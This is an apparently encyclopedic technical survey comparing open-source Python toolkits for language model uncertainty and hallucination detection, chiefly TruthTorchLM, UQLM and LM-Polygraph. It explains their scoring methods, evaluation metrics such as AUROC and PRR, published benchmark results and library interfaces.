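# Open-source toolkits for language model uncertainty and hallucination detection: TruthTorchLM, UQLM and others

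## What these toolkits compute and which ones are compared

Toolkits for language model uncertainty are software libraries that give a large language model's answer a score meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. A confidence score rises with that likelihood, while an uncertainty score falls. Apart from the older library LM-Polygraph, the two broadest toolkits are TruthTorchLM, from the University of Southern California and the bank Capital One, and UQLM, from the American health company CVS Health. Both are free Python packages.

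These libraries try to detect hallucinations, which their papers define slightly differently. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) defines them as false or misleading content that a model generates. *TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) includes anything factually or logically incorrect, such as an arithmetic error or an invented date. The difference mostly disappears in measurement, because evaluators compare each answer with a reference and count any wrong answer as a hallucination, whatever the cause.

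### From one question to one score

One question in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions by trivia enthusiasts, is "How many symphonies did Jean Sibelius compose?" The reference answer is seven.

The library first sends the question to the model and keeps the reply, say "Seven", as the original response, which is the answer it will score. Many methods then send the same prompt several more times, with some randomness in the generation, to get sampled responses. The UQLM paper's code example uses five. Suppose they are "Seven", "Sibelius wrote seven symphonies", "Eight", "He composed seven" and "Seven".

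One source of evidence about the answer is the texts themselves. Only two of the five samples match the original letter by letter, although four agree with it. Many methods therefore compare meanings with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. An NLI model that works as intended would put the four sevens together and leave out "Eight". *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that collect $K$ responses, fill a $K \times K$ matrix with the similarity of every pair, and reduce the matrix to one number. Semantic entropy, the best-known related method, groups answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups.

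Token probabilities are another kind of evidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the answer's first token given the prompt, $p_2$ that of the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on to the last token, $p_L$. The probability of the whole answer is then the product

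$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_L.$$

Libraries usually add up the logarithms of these factors, called log-probabilities. A product of numbers below one shrinks with every token, so a ten-token answer with each token at 0.9 scores about 0.35, while a one-token answer at 0.9 scores 0.9. Length normalisation removes this effect of length by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, so both answers score 0.9 when the average is converted back to a probability.

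Other methods prompt the model to state its confidence, have a second model assess the answer, search the web for evidence, or train a classifier on the model's internal activations.

The library then converts the evidence, whatever its kind, into a score. For the samples above, the simplest score would be the share that agree with the original answer, 0.8. All of UQLM's scores lie between 0 and 1. Some TruthTorchLM methods also stay within that range, while others return zero or any negative number. Calibration maps these raw scores to values that can be read as probabilities, and it normally needs a set of questions with known answers. Without it, there is no guarantee that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct.

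In a live application, the process ends there. Evaluation adds one more stage, in which a correctness judge (called a grader in UQLM) labels each answer right or wrong against a reference. The judge can be a string-matching rule or another language model. A metric then summarises how well the scores separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Every stage has its own settings, such as the randomness of the samples or the choice of judge, so two libraries can run a method of the same name on the same model and produce different numbers.

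### Uncertainty and truth

Repeated sampling measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, without checking that answer against any record of Sibelius's work. A model that learned "eight" from bad training data might answer "eight" six times out of six and get a perfect consistency score for a false answer. A model can also look uncertain when all its answers are correct, for example if it is asked to name any one of the symphonies and gives a different title each time. Vashurin and colleagues similarly point out that wording and the choice of what to mention add to a model's uncertainty without bearing on whether the answer is true.

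Yaldiz and colleagues call TruthTorchLM's score a truth value and treat uncertainty as one kind of evidence for it, alongside retrieved documents, web search, other models and classifiers trained on labelled answers. Bouchard and colleagues deliberately leave documents and search out of UQLM. In their view, methods that compare an answer with its source can approve a response that merely repeats the prompt's phrasing, and web search adds delay and can introduce errors.

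When Yaldiz and colleagues ran their methods on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the web-search check separated right answers from wrong ones less well than semantic entropy did, with both models they tried. In principle the broader approach should do better, because asking the same model again cannot expose a mistake it makes consistently. Methods trained on labelled answers did do better on that dataset, but they need the labels.

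### Black-box, grey-box and white-box

Methods differ in how much access to the model they need. The least demanding need only the generated text. Others also need the probabilities of the output tokens, and the most demanding need the model's internal states, such as hidden activations or attention weights. All of this is available for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. API-only models run on the provider's servers, so users cannot access internal states and can get token probabilities only if the provider returns them.

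The papers use the same words for different things:

| What the method needs | TruthTorchLM | UQLM | LM-Polygraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned text only | black-box | black-box | black-box |
| Token probabilities | grey-box | white-box | white-box |
| Internal states | white-box | no such scorers | white-box |

The P(True) method prompts the model to say whether its own answer is true and measures the probability of the word "True". Yaldiz and colleagues classify it as grey-box, while Bouchard and colleagues classify it as white-box. UQLM's white-box scorers work with many API-only models, but a reader who knows only the paper by Yaldiz and colleagues could easily conclude that they require a local copy of the model. LM-Polygraph's labels are also confusing. On its page in the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python software, the code example uses a class named BlackboxModel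 to compute perplexity, a method that the page's table marks as white-box. Only TruthTorchLM's three-way division separates all the cases, so from here on, for every library, grey-box methods are those that use token probabilities and white-box methods are those that use internal states.

### AUROC and PRR

Both of the usual metrics depend only on how a score ranks answers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

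AUROC needs every answer to be either right or wrong. In translation or summarisation quality comes in degrees, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues object that the choice has been arbitrary enough to make results from different papers incomparable. The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, avoids the cut-off. The idea is to throw away the least certain answers and watch the average quality of the rest. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a paper on programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, has the calculation in full. Sort the $n$ answers from least to most uncertain, and let $q_1$ be the quality of the first answer in that order, $q_2$ that of the second, and so on. At a rejection rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, drop the most uncertain share $\alpha$ of the answers, rounding their number down, and average the $m$ answers that remain:

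$$Q(\alpha) = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \cdots + q_m}{m}.$$

The area under this curve means little alone, because it depends on how good the model is. PRR therefore places it between two reference areas, one for rejection at random and one for an oracle that always rejects the worst remaining answer:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unc}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

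A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, and a PRR of 0 is no better than chance. PRR can also be negative, although Yaldiz and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. They report a PRR of −0.024 for an attention-based method on school mathematics problems. A negative value means that rejecting the answers marked as uncertain made the remaining answers worse.

AUROC and PRR can disagree, and a small invented case shows why. Six answers, three right and three wrong, come out in two different orders:

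| Order, most confident first | AUROC | PRR | PRR up to 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.78 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

AUROC depends on the number of misordered pairs, and both orders have two, so their AUROC is the same. PRR is lower for the first order because its confident wrong answer stays in the kept set until nearly all the others have been rejected, and it makes up a larger share of the set as the set shrinks. The last column stops the calculation at 50% rejection, following *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on language model agents that defer when they are uncertain, so that extreme rejection cannot inflate the quality figures. On these six answers, stopping there reverses the ranking. Six answers are far too few for a real test, but AUROC and PRR also disagree on real data. On TriviaQA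 with the open-weight model LLaMA-3-8B, Yaldiz and colleagues found that their library's SelfDetection method scored higher than another of its methods, MARS, on AUROC (0.780 to 0.763) but lower on PRR (0.590 to 0.635).

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) uses an older version of PRR that replaces rejected predictions with an oracle's instead of discarding them, so the set never shrinks. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this version equals $2 \times \mathrm{AUROC} - 1$ and so adds nothing to AUROC; both orders in the table would get 0.56. TruthTorchLM's published figures do not fit this formula. Its highest AUROC on TriviaQA with LLaMA-3-8B is 0.861, which would give a PRR of 0.722, but the reported PRR is 0.783, so the library must be computing a different version of PRR.

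Neither metric tests calibration. If every score were divided by ten, AUROC and PRR would not move.

### The libraries

LM-Polygraph came first, and both newer papers compare their toolkits with it. Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues (2023) put uncertainty methods from many research papers behind one Python interface and added a benchmark for comparing them, which Vashurin and colleagues later extended. The code has a permissive MIT licence, and the method table for version 0.5.0 has 37 rows. Yaldiz and colleagues object that the library covers only uncertainty and lacks document checks, tools and supervised methods. Some of its methods do need training data, but they use it to model familiar inputs, not to learn which answers are correct. Bouchard and colleagues call the collection valuable but think it could be easier for non-specialists to use. They also note that it builds on Hugging Face,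 the main platform for downloadable models, though this is less of a limitation now that version 0.5.0 also works with any service that follows OpenAI's API format.

TruthTorchLM is mainly a library for researchers. Its twelve authors, most of them at the University of Southern California or Capital One, presented it in the system demonstrations at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing, and reported that it has over 30 methods. Each method is a Python class with a standard interface, so researchers can add their own and test it against the others on built-in datasets. Models run locally through Hugging Face or remotely through LiteLLM, a package that gives many providers' APIs a common calling format. The library has an MIT licence. In August 2026, its PyPI page still showed version 0.1.19, released that February.

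UQLM, by contrast, is for practitioners who want to flag doubtful answers in an application and have no reference answers when the model responds. Its six authors all work at CVS Health, and their paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. A longer companion paper, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, covers the scorers and the experiments. The package connects to models through LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models, and one call both generates the answers and scores them. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, the repository dates from April 2025 and has the Apache 2.0 licence, which is also permissive. The 2026 paper describes four families of scorers, while version 0.6.8, current in November 2026 on PyPI's *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* page,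 also has scorers for the separate claims in a long text and for generated code.

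## The methods in TruthTorchLM

Scoring methods in TruthTorchLM are called truth methods. They share a base class, TruthMethod, which provides the standard interface. Yaldiz and colleagues describe its central function, forward, as taking data from the generation, such as the answer's tokens, the model and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and returning one number, the truth value. The function runs after the model has finished writing, so it cannot change the answer. Anyone who adds a method has to write its forward function.

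Most users never call `forward` directly. They pass a list of methods to `generate_with_truth_value`, together with the conversation and the usual generation settings. They also pass either a local model with its tokenizer or the name of an API-only model. The function returns the generated answer with one truth value per method and, on request, details of each calculation. On the package page for version 0.1.19, Yaldiz and colleagues give an example of scoring one answer with three methods at once. The output also includes normalised truth values, but they warn that these are meaningless until the user has calibrated the methods.

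The interface is still changing. Code written for version 0.1.5 to score long answers needs editing to work with 0.1.19, because the developers renamed arguments such as `stmt_check_methods` (now `claim_check_methods`).

### 25 named methods

The package page repeats the paper's figure of over 30 methods but lists only 25. For version 0.1.5, Yaldiz and colleagues claimed 23 methods and named them all. The list has since gained only MiniCheck and DirectionalEntailmentGraph, and may have fallen behind the code. It counts variants separately, so the 25 entries come from 18 research papers. Methods missing from the list may be in the truth_methods module of the installed version.

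The paper classifies 18 methods by what they require:

| Access | Sampling | Labelled data | Documents | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | no | no | no | VerbalizedConfidence |
| Black-box | yes | no | no | SelfDetection, CrossExamination, MultiLLMCollab, Eccentricity, Matrix-Degree, KernelLanguageEntropy, DirectionalEntailmentGraph |
| Black-box | no | no | yes | GoogleSearchCheck, MiniCheck |
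| Grey-box | no | no | no | MARS, PTrue |
| Grey-box | yes | no | no | SemanticEntropy, SAR |
| Grey-box | no | yes | no | LARS |
| White-box | no | no | no | AttentionScore |
| White-box | yes | no | no | Inside |
| White-box | no | yes | no | SAPLMA |

The package page lists four more methods. Confidence and Entropy are based on the probability of whole answers, while NumSemanticSetUncertainty and SumEigenUncertainty are based on comparing samples. The page also lists the two halves of SAR separately.

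### Token weighting: MARS and SAR

Length normalisation gives every token in an answer the same weight. If a model has to name the Red Planet and replies "Mars is the Red Planet", only the first word answers the question, yet the other words count just as much. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, proposed raising each token's probability to a power that depends on its importance:

$$\mathrm{MARS} = p_1^{w_1} \times p_2^{w_2} \times \cdots \times p_L^{w_L}, \qquad w_l = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_l}{2}.$$

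The importance values $u_l$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Half of each weight is therefore ordinary length normalisation, and the other half depends on meaning.

To get the importance values, Bakman and colleagues split the answer into phrases and remove one phrase at a time. They score each shortened answer with an existing model for grading quiz answers, which takes a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the candidate is correct. They use the full generated answer as the reference, so MARS needs no known answer. If the shortened answer gets a probability of $o$, the missing phrase gets a raw importance of $1 - o$. MARS then applies a softmax to turn the raw values into shares that add up to 1, and divides each phrase's share equally among its tokens.

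The softmax has a temperature of 0.01, which makes it close to winner-takes-all. A phrase whose raw importance is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 148 times its share. Suppose the example answer has five tokens, with a probability of 0.5 for "Mars" and 0.95 for each of the others. Length normalisation gives a score of 0.84. If "Mars" gets all the importance, its weight is 0.6, the others have 0.1 each, and the score drops to 0.65.

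Running the grader once per phrase would be slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a small network, with 110 million parameters, that identifies the phrases and their importance in a single pass.

SAR, from *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023), applies a similar idea to both tokens and whole answers. The token part, tokenSAR, removes one token at a time and uses a sentence-similarity model to measure how much the meaning changes. If $r_l$ is the change for token $l$, the uncertainty score is

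$$\mathrm{tokenSAR} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{r_l}{r_1 + \cdots + r_L} \log p_l.$$

The second part, sentSAR, needs $K$ sampled responses. It raises the probability of each response according to how closely the others resemble it:

$$\mathrm{sentSAR} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\Big(P_k + \frac{1}{t} \sum_{j \neq k} g_{kj} P_j\Big).$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability of response $k$, $g_{kj}$ is its similarity to response $j$, and $t$ is a constant that controls how much agreement matters. An answer phrased in unusual words can still get a low uncertainty score if the other samples mean the same thing. Full SAR puts token-weighted probabilities into the second formula.

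Token weighting helps most when a method scores a single answer. *Do Not Design, Learn* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2024) compared the options on TriviaQA with the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B. Length normalisation had an AUROC of 0.748, tokenSAR 0.792 and MARS 0.799. Inside semantic entropy, which already draws on five samples, the same three scores gave nearly identical results, at 0.835, 0.839 and 0.835. Bakman and colleagues had earlier called the improvement from MARS universal, but in this comparison MARS did slightly worse than length normalisation on single answers from Llama-2-13B (0.641 against 0.655). *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's knowledge back to its training data, still uses MARS to measure uncertainty.

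### Trained scorers: LARS and SAPLMA

*Do Not Design, Learn* introduced LARS (Learnable Response Scoring) because some problems with token probabilities are hard to fix with hand-made weights. In the answer "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa", every token can have a high probability, even "might", which signals doubt. Token probabilities are also biased by subject. Llama-2-7B was about equally accurate on TriviaQA questions about dates and about people, but it gave higher probabilities to the tokens of dates.

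LARS learns the scoring rule from examples. For each training question, Yaldiz and colleagues generated six answers, removed duplicates and had GPT-3.5-turbo label the rest right or wrong. They then trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model with 125 million parameters, to predict the label from the question, the answer and the token probabilities. If the network's output is $o$ and the label $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training minimises the binary cross-entropy

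$$-g \log \sigma(o) - (1-g)\log(1-\sigma(o)),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Probabilities are hard to feed into a network designed for words. RoBERTa-base represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, and a single probability would have little effect alongside them. LARS therefore divides the interval from 0 to 1 into ranges that each hold a similar share of the training tokens, and gives each range its own block of the vector. With eight ranges, for example, a probability in the third range becomes a vector with equal positive values in positions 193 to 288 and zeros everywhere else. LARS inserts each probability's vector into the input directly after the corresponding answer token.

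LARS works better with both the text and the probabilities than with either alone. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, it had an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.750 for a version that used only the text and 0.721 for one that used only the probabilities. Training on a thousand labelled questions was enough to beat the best untrained method. LARS also needs only one answer per question, whereas the entropy methods in the same experiments needed five samples.

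LARS's main weakness is that it transfers poorly to new tasks. When Yaldiz and colleagues trained it on quiz questions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B was 0.684. Training on GSM8K gave 0.836, while length normalisation, which needs no training, gave 0.686. Changing the language model lowered the AUROC less. On LLaMA-3-8B's quiz answers, a scorer trained on answers from Llama-2-7B reached 0.836, compared with 0.874 for one trained on LLaMA-3-8B's own. Another reason for caution is that GPT-3.5-turbo judged both the training and test answers, so LARS may have learned some of the judge's tendencies as well as the difference between right and wrong answers.

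SAPLMA also learns from labelled answers, but its input is the language model's activations. The user runs each answer through the model, saves the activations at one layer and trains a small neural network to predict from them whether the answer is correct. A new answer then needs only one pass through this network. Yaldiz and colleagues point out that the best layer differs from model to model and that a trained network doesn't work with a model whose activations have a different size. SAPLMA can't be used with API-only models, while LARS works wherever the provider returns token probabilities.

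### Internal states without labels: INSIDE and AttentionScore

INSIDE measures how much the sampled responses differ inside the model, not in their wording. For each of $K$ responses it takes a vector of activations from a middle layer, and from these vectors it computes a $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score, called EigenScore, is

$$\frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \lambda_k,$$

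where $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, $I$ is the identity matrix and the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. If all the responses mean the same thing, their vectors nearly coincide, most eigenvalues are close to $\alpha$, and the score is very low. Varied responses raise it. EigenScore is therefore an uncertainty score, and its sign has to be reversed to give a truth value.

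AttentionScore needs only the original response. Attention weights describe how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. For one attention head, they form a square matrix $A$ with zeros above the diagonal, because no token can draw on later ones. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so

$$\log \det A = \sum_i \log a_{ii},$$

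where $a_{ii}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to itself. AttentionScore combines these values across the heads of a layer. This is cheap, but the link between a token's attention to itself and the truth of an answer is much less direct than in the other methods.

### Follow-up questions: SelfDetection, CrossExamination, MultiLLMCollab and verbalised confidence

SelfDetection rewrites the question in several ways (five in the package's example), collects an answer to each version and groups the answers by meaning. The score falls if the answers change with the wording. This can expose an answer that depends on a particular phrasing, which ordinary sampling would miss because it repeats the same prompt.

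CrossExamination uses two models, or two copies of the same one. An examiner receives the answer and questions the model that gave it, often with follow-ups that depend on the replies. It then decides whether the replies fit the original answer. A model that has invented a date may contradict itself when asked about events around that date, but the method would miss a false belief that the model holds consistently.

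MultiLLMCollab uses other language models to check an answer. In the cooperative version described in the underlying research, the other models comment on the proposed answer, and a judge uses their comments to accept or reject it. In the competitive version, they argue for a different answer to test whether the first model changes its own. Models with different training data can catch errors that the answering model repeats every time, provided they don't make the same errors.

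VerbalizedConfidence, which takes the least compute of these methods, prompts the model to state how likely its answer is to be correct. It needs no samples, token probabilities or second model. However, the number is generated like any other text, and models tend to give a few round values, so many answers can end up with the same score.

### Search results and documents: GoogleSearchCheck and MiniCheck

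GoogleSearchCheck follows FacTool, which uses a language model to turn a claim into search queries and then judge whether the results support the claim. The score depends on the queries and search results as well as the model's judgement.

MiniCheck is a small model trained for fact-checking. The user finds and supplies a document, and MiniCheck estimates whether it supports a given claim. This suits applications that already retrieve documents, such as a customer-service assistant with access to a company's manuals. MiniCheck does not check whether the document itself is accurate.

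### The published comparison

Yaldiz and colleagues tested 16 of the methods on LLaMA-3-8B and OpenAI's API-only GPT-4o-mini. They drew 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and a language model judged the answers against the references. They also used 50 FactScore-Bio prompts for short biographies. They split the biographies into separate claims, 1,764 for LLaMA-3-8B and 1,290 for GPT-4o-mini. These claims have no reference answers, so they labeled them with SAFE, which automatically checks claims through Google searches.

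The table shows AUROC for 13 of the 16 methods:

| Method | TriviaQA, LLaMA | GSM8K, LLaMA | FactScore-Bio, LLaMA | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, GPT | FactScore-Bio, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.677 | 0.852 | 0.840 | 0.640 |
| SAPLMA | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 | – | – | – |
| Eccentricity | 0.809 | 0.703 | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.754 | 0.671 |
| SAR | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.674 | 0.835 | 0.764 | 0.671 |
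| SemanticEntropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.735 | 0.681 |
| SelfDetection | 0.780 | 0.556 | 0.687 | 0.799 | 0.736 | 0.671 |
| MARS | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.660 | 0.792 | 0.735 | 0.655 |
| VerbalizedConfidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.652 | 0.717 |
| Inside | 0.711 | 0.689 | 0.636 | – | – | – |
| GoogleSearchCheck | 0.672 | – | – | 0.779 | – | – |
| CrossExamination | 0.664 | 0.585 | 0.683 | 0.718 | 0.768 | 0.635 |
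| MultiLLMCollab | 0.632 | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.778 | 0.933 | 0.671 |
| AttentionScore | 0.523 | 0.503 | 0.644 | – | – | – |

With LLaMA-3-8B, the scorers trained on labelled answers lead on both GSM8K and TriviaQA. LARS scores 0.834 on GSM8K, almost the same as the 0.836 it reached in the earlier paper after training on GSM8K, so the scorer in this test had probably been trained on similar problems too. The package's example creates LARS without any training data, which suggests that the library includes an already trained scorer. On an unfamiliar task, the earlier result of 0.684 may be a better guide to its performance.

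Methods that weren't trained on labels gained little from access to the model's internal states. INSIDE scored well below Eccentricity on TriviaQA, even though Eccentricity needs only the text of the samples, and AttentionScore was close to chance on both short-answer datasets.

MultiLLMCollab has both the highest figure in the table and one of the lowest for short answers. On GSM8K it reached 0.933 with GPT-4o-mini but only 0.689 with LLaMA-3-8B. Yaldiz and colleagues do not explain the gap. It may be because the answering model has to weigh the other models' comments itself, and GPT-4o-mini is better at judging a mathematical argument. VerbalizedConfidence also depends heavily on the setting. With GPT-4o-mini, it came second on TriviaQA but last among the methods tested on GSM8K.

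Some differences between methods are too small to support a ranking. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.014. Yaldiz and colleagues call SAR the best method without labels on TriviaQA with LLaMA-3-8B, but Eccentricity has a slightly higher AUROC (0.809 to 0.804), and SAR leads only on PRR (0.679 to 0.645). The web-search check also compares better on PRR with GPT-4o-mini, where it ties with semantic entropy at 0.673 despite its lower AUROC. On FactScore-Bio, the order is even less certain because nearly all the methods fall between 0.63 and 0.70 and claims from the same biography are not independent.

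The results also differ from those the same research group published a year earlier. On TriviaQA with LLaMA-3-8B, *Do Not Design, Learn* reports 0.736 for SAPLMA, while the library paper reports 0.850. Eccentricity fell from 0.853 to 0.809, which reversed the ranking of the two methods. P(True) fell from 0.842 to 0.727, probably because the earlier prompt showed the model several sampled answers and the library's version works without samples. A different choice of layer could explain part of the change for SAPLMA, although the test questions also differed. LARS came first in both papers.

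Both language models date from 2024, and the figures may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. Independent results from the library on newer models are hard to find. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) cites TruthTorchLM, but its experiments may not have used the library. Yaldiz and colleagues advise users to rule out the methods their application cannot support and then test the rest on their own data.

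### Overlap with LM-Polygraph

LM-Polygraph's package page for version 0.5.0, *Uncertainty Estimation Toolkit for Transformer Language Models*, marks six methods as needing training data. Two of them train several models and measure how much they disagree. The other four are density-based methods, which estimate how unusual a new input is compared with the training inputs. LARS and SAPLMA do not appear on that page or in the June 2026 version of the library's module list, *lm_polygraph.estimators package*. Yaldiz and colleagues' objection about supervised methods therefore still holds for scorers of that kind.

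LM-Polygraph also has several of the methods described above, including AttentionScore, EigenScore, all three forms of SAR and two versions of verbalised confidence, which request the probability either with the answer or afterwards. Its lists do not include MARS, SelfDetection, CrossExamination, MultiLLMCollab or the two document-based checks, so TruthTorchLM is the one to use for those, as it is for LARS and SAPLMA.

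## The methods in UQLM

UQLM sorts its scorers into classes by the kind of evidence they use. A user creates an object of one class and gives it a LangChain chat model, a Python object that connects to a language model. The language model can run at a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or locally through a program such as Ollama. The scorer's `generate_and_score` method takes a list of prompts, collects the model's answers and returns each one with a confidence score. If the user already has answers, the `score` method scores them without generating new ones.

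UQLM keeps every score between 0 and 1, with higher meaning more confident, so it has to convert some measures. Entropy, for example, rises as the samples disagree, so the library rescales it and subtracts it from 1 to get a score called negentropy. The shared scale lets the library average scores from different kinds of scorers, which would make little sense with TruthTorchLM's raw truth values. Without calibration, though, an exact-match score of 0.8 and a judge's rating of 0.8 can correspond to very different chances that the answer is right.

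Setting `use_best=True` can change the answer UQLM returns. UQLM then groups the responses by meaning, finds the most probable group and returns the most common response in it. If the model first answered "Eight" to the Sibelius question and then "Seven" five times, the user would get "Seven". Because this option can change the model's accuracy as well as its scores, evaluation results with and without it are not comparable.

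Prompts can also contain images and earlier turns of a conversation. CVS Health's *Release Notes* (2026) list this feature as new in version 0.3.0, when it was in beta and did not work with judges.

### Scorers by class

Bouchard and Chauhan list the scorers below on the package page for version 0.6.8, along with separate classes for long texts and code. The last column gives the closest method in TruthTorchLM's published list, if there is one.

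| Class | Scorer | Needs | Extra model calls per answer | In TruthTorchLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackBoxUQ | Discrete semantic entropy | text | one per sample | SemanticEntropy, which also uses token probabilities |
| BlackBoxUQ | Number of semantic sets | text | one per sample | NumSemanticSetUncertainty |
| BlackBoxUQ | Exact match, non-contradiction, entailment, BERTScore, cosine similarity | text | one per sample | – |
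| WhiteBoxUQ | Sequence probability, raw or length-normalised | token probabilities | none | Confidence |
| WhiteBoxUQ | Minimum token probability, probability margin, mean and minimum top-K token negentropy | token probabilities | none | – |
| WhiteBoxUQ | P(True) | token probabilities | one | PTrue |
| WhiteBoxUQ | Semantic entropy | token probabilities | one per sample | SemanticEntropy |
| WhiteBoxUQ | Monte Carlo sequence probability | token probabilities | one per sample | Entropy, a close relative |
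| WhiteBoxUQ | CoCoA, semantic density | token probabilities | one per sample | – |
| LLMPanel | LLM judges | text | one per judge | VerbalizedConfidence, if the model judges itself |
| UQEnsemble | Default ensemble | text | one per sample, plus one judge call | – |
| UQEnsemble | Custom or tuned ensemble | depends on the scorers | depends on the scorers | – |

The probability margin is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position, averaged across positions. Top-K token negentropy measures how concentrated the model's probability is on a few of the K most likely tokens. CoCoA multiplies the answer's probability by its similarity to the sampled answers, so an answer scores well only if both are high.

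UQLM overlaps little with TruthTorchLM. It has no counterpart to LARS or SAPLMA, but it has more of the simple measures, such as exact match and the lowest token probability. Its judges and ensembles are also much more developed, which is the main reason to choose it over TruthTorchLM for methods that work with any model.

Much of this list is recent. According to CVS Health, version 0.4.0 added eleven scorers in November 2025, including P(True), CoCoA and semantic density, and the ensemble class did not accept most of the new token-probability scorers until version 0.5.4, released in January 2026. Version 0.5.0 removed the scorer `normalized_probability`, and `sequence_probability` now returns the length-normalised value unless the user sets `length_normalize` to false, which affects comparisons of results across versions.

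### Language models as judges

A judge in UQLM is a language model that reads a question and a proposed answer and rates whether the answer is correct. Unlike a grader, it sees no reference answer. The user passes one or more judges to LLMPanel and chooses a template for each:

| Template | Ratings the judge can give | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | incorrect, correct | 0, 1 |
| Ternary | incorrect, uncertain, correct | 0, 0.5, 1 |
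| Continuous | any number in the range | 0 to 1 |
| Five-point (Likert) | completely incorrect, mostly incorrect, partially correct, mostly correct, completely correct | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

CVS Health's reference page for the judge class, *uqlm.judges.judge.LLMJudge*, lists the ternary template as the default. Users can also define their own categories and assign a score to each. One setting adds context to the instructions, such as the conventions of a medical field, and another adds an explanation to each judge's rating.

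The template limits how finely a judge can rank answers. A single binary judge produces only two scores, so most pairs of answers are tied. Because ties count half, its AUROC is the average of the share of right answers it approves and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A judge that approves 90% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones has an AUROC of 0.75, and changing the threshold can't make it stricter or more lenient. The continuous template allows more thresholds if the judge uses the range of scores available.

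In their experiments, Bouchard and Chauhan asked the judge for a number from 0 to 100 and divided it by 100. Their prompt contained two examples, a rating of 4 for the claim that Benjamin Franklin was the first president of the United States and a rating of 99 for the claim that 2 + 2 is 4. Neither example shows how to rate a doubtful answer, which may encourage extreme ratings.

LLMPanel returns each judge's score and summaries such as the average, median and minimum. If three ternary judges rate an answer 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.67, the median is 1 and the minimum is 0. The single low score determines the minimum but doesn't affect the median, so the minimum suits applications in which a missed error is worse than an unnecessary review. Averaging also reduces ties, since three ternary judges can produce seven different averages. An older CVS Health example notebook, *LLM-as-a-Judge*,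 also offered majority voting.

The model that generated the answer can also be one of the judges. This requires no second provider but, as with CrossExamination, can miss an error that the model makes consistently. Bouchard and Chauhan cite earlier research in which a panel of smaller models judged better and with less bias than one large model.

### The default ensemble

UQEnsemble computes a weighted average of any scorers the user selects. If the user selects none, it uses BSDetector, a method published by Jiuhai Chen and Jonas Mueller in 2023. BSDetector combines exact match, non-contradiction, and the language model's judgment of its own answer, obtained with the ternary template. Non-contradiction is one minus the NLI model's probability that the original response and a sampled response contradict each other, averaged over the samples.

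The combination has two levels. BSDetector first averages non-contradiction, $N$, and exact match, $E$, into one measure of consistency, and then averages that measure with the model's judgement, $J$:

$$C = \beta\,\big[\alpha N + (1-\alpha) E\big] + (1-\beta)\,J.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants between 0 and 1. Multiplying out gives weights of $\alpha\beta$ for non-contradiction, $(1-\alpha)\beta$ for exact match and $1-\beta$ for the judgement. These add up to 1, so $C$ also stays between 0 and 1. Bouchard and colleagues do not print the default values in their paper, but users who need to report them can take them from the code of their installed version.

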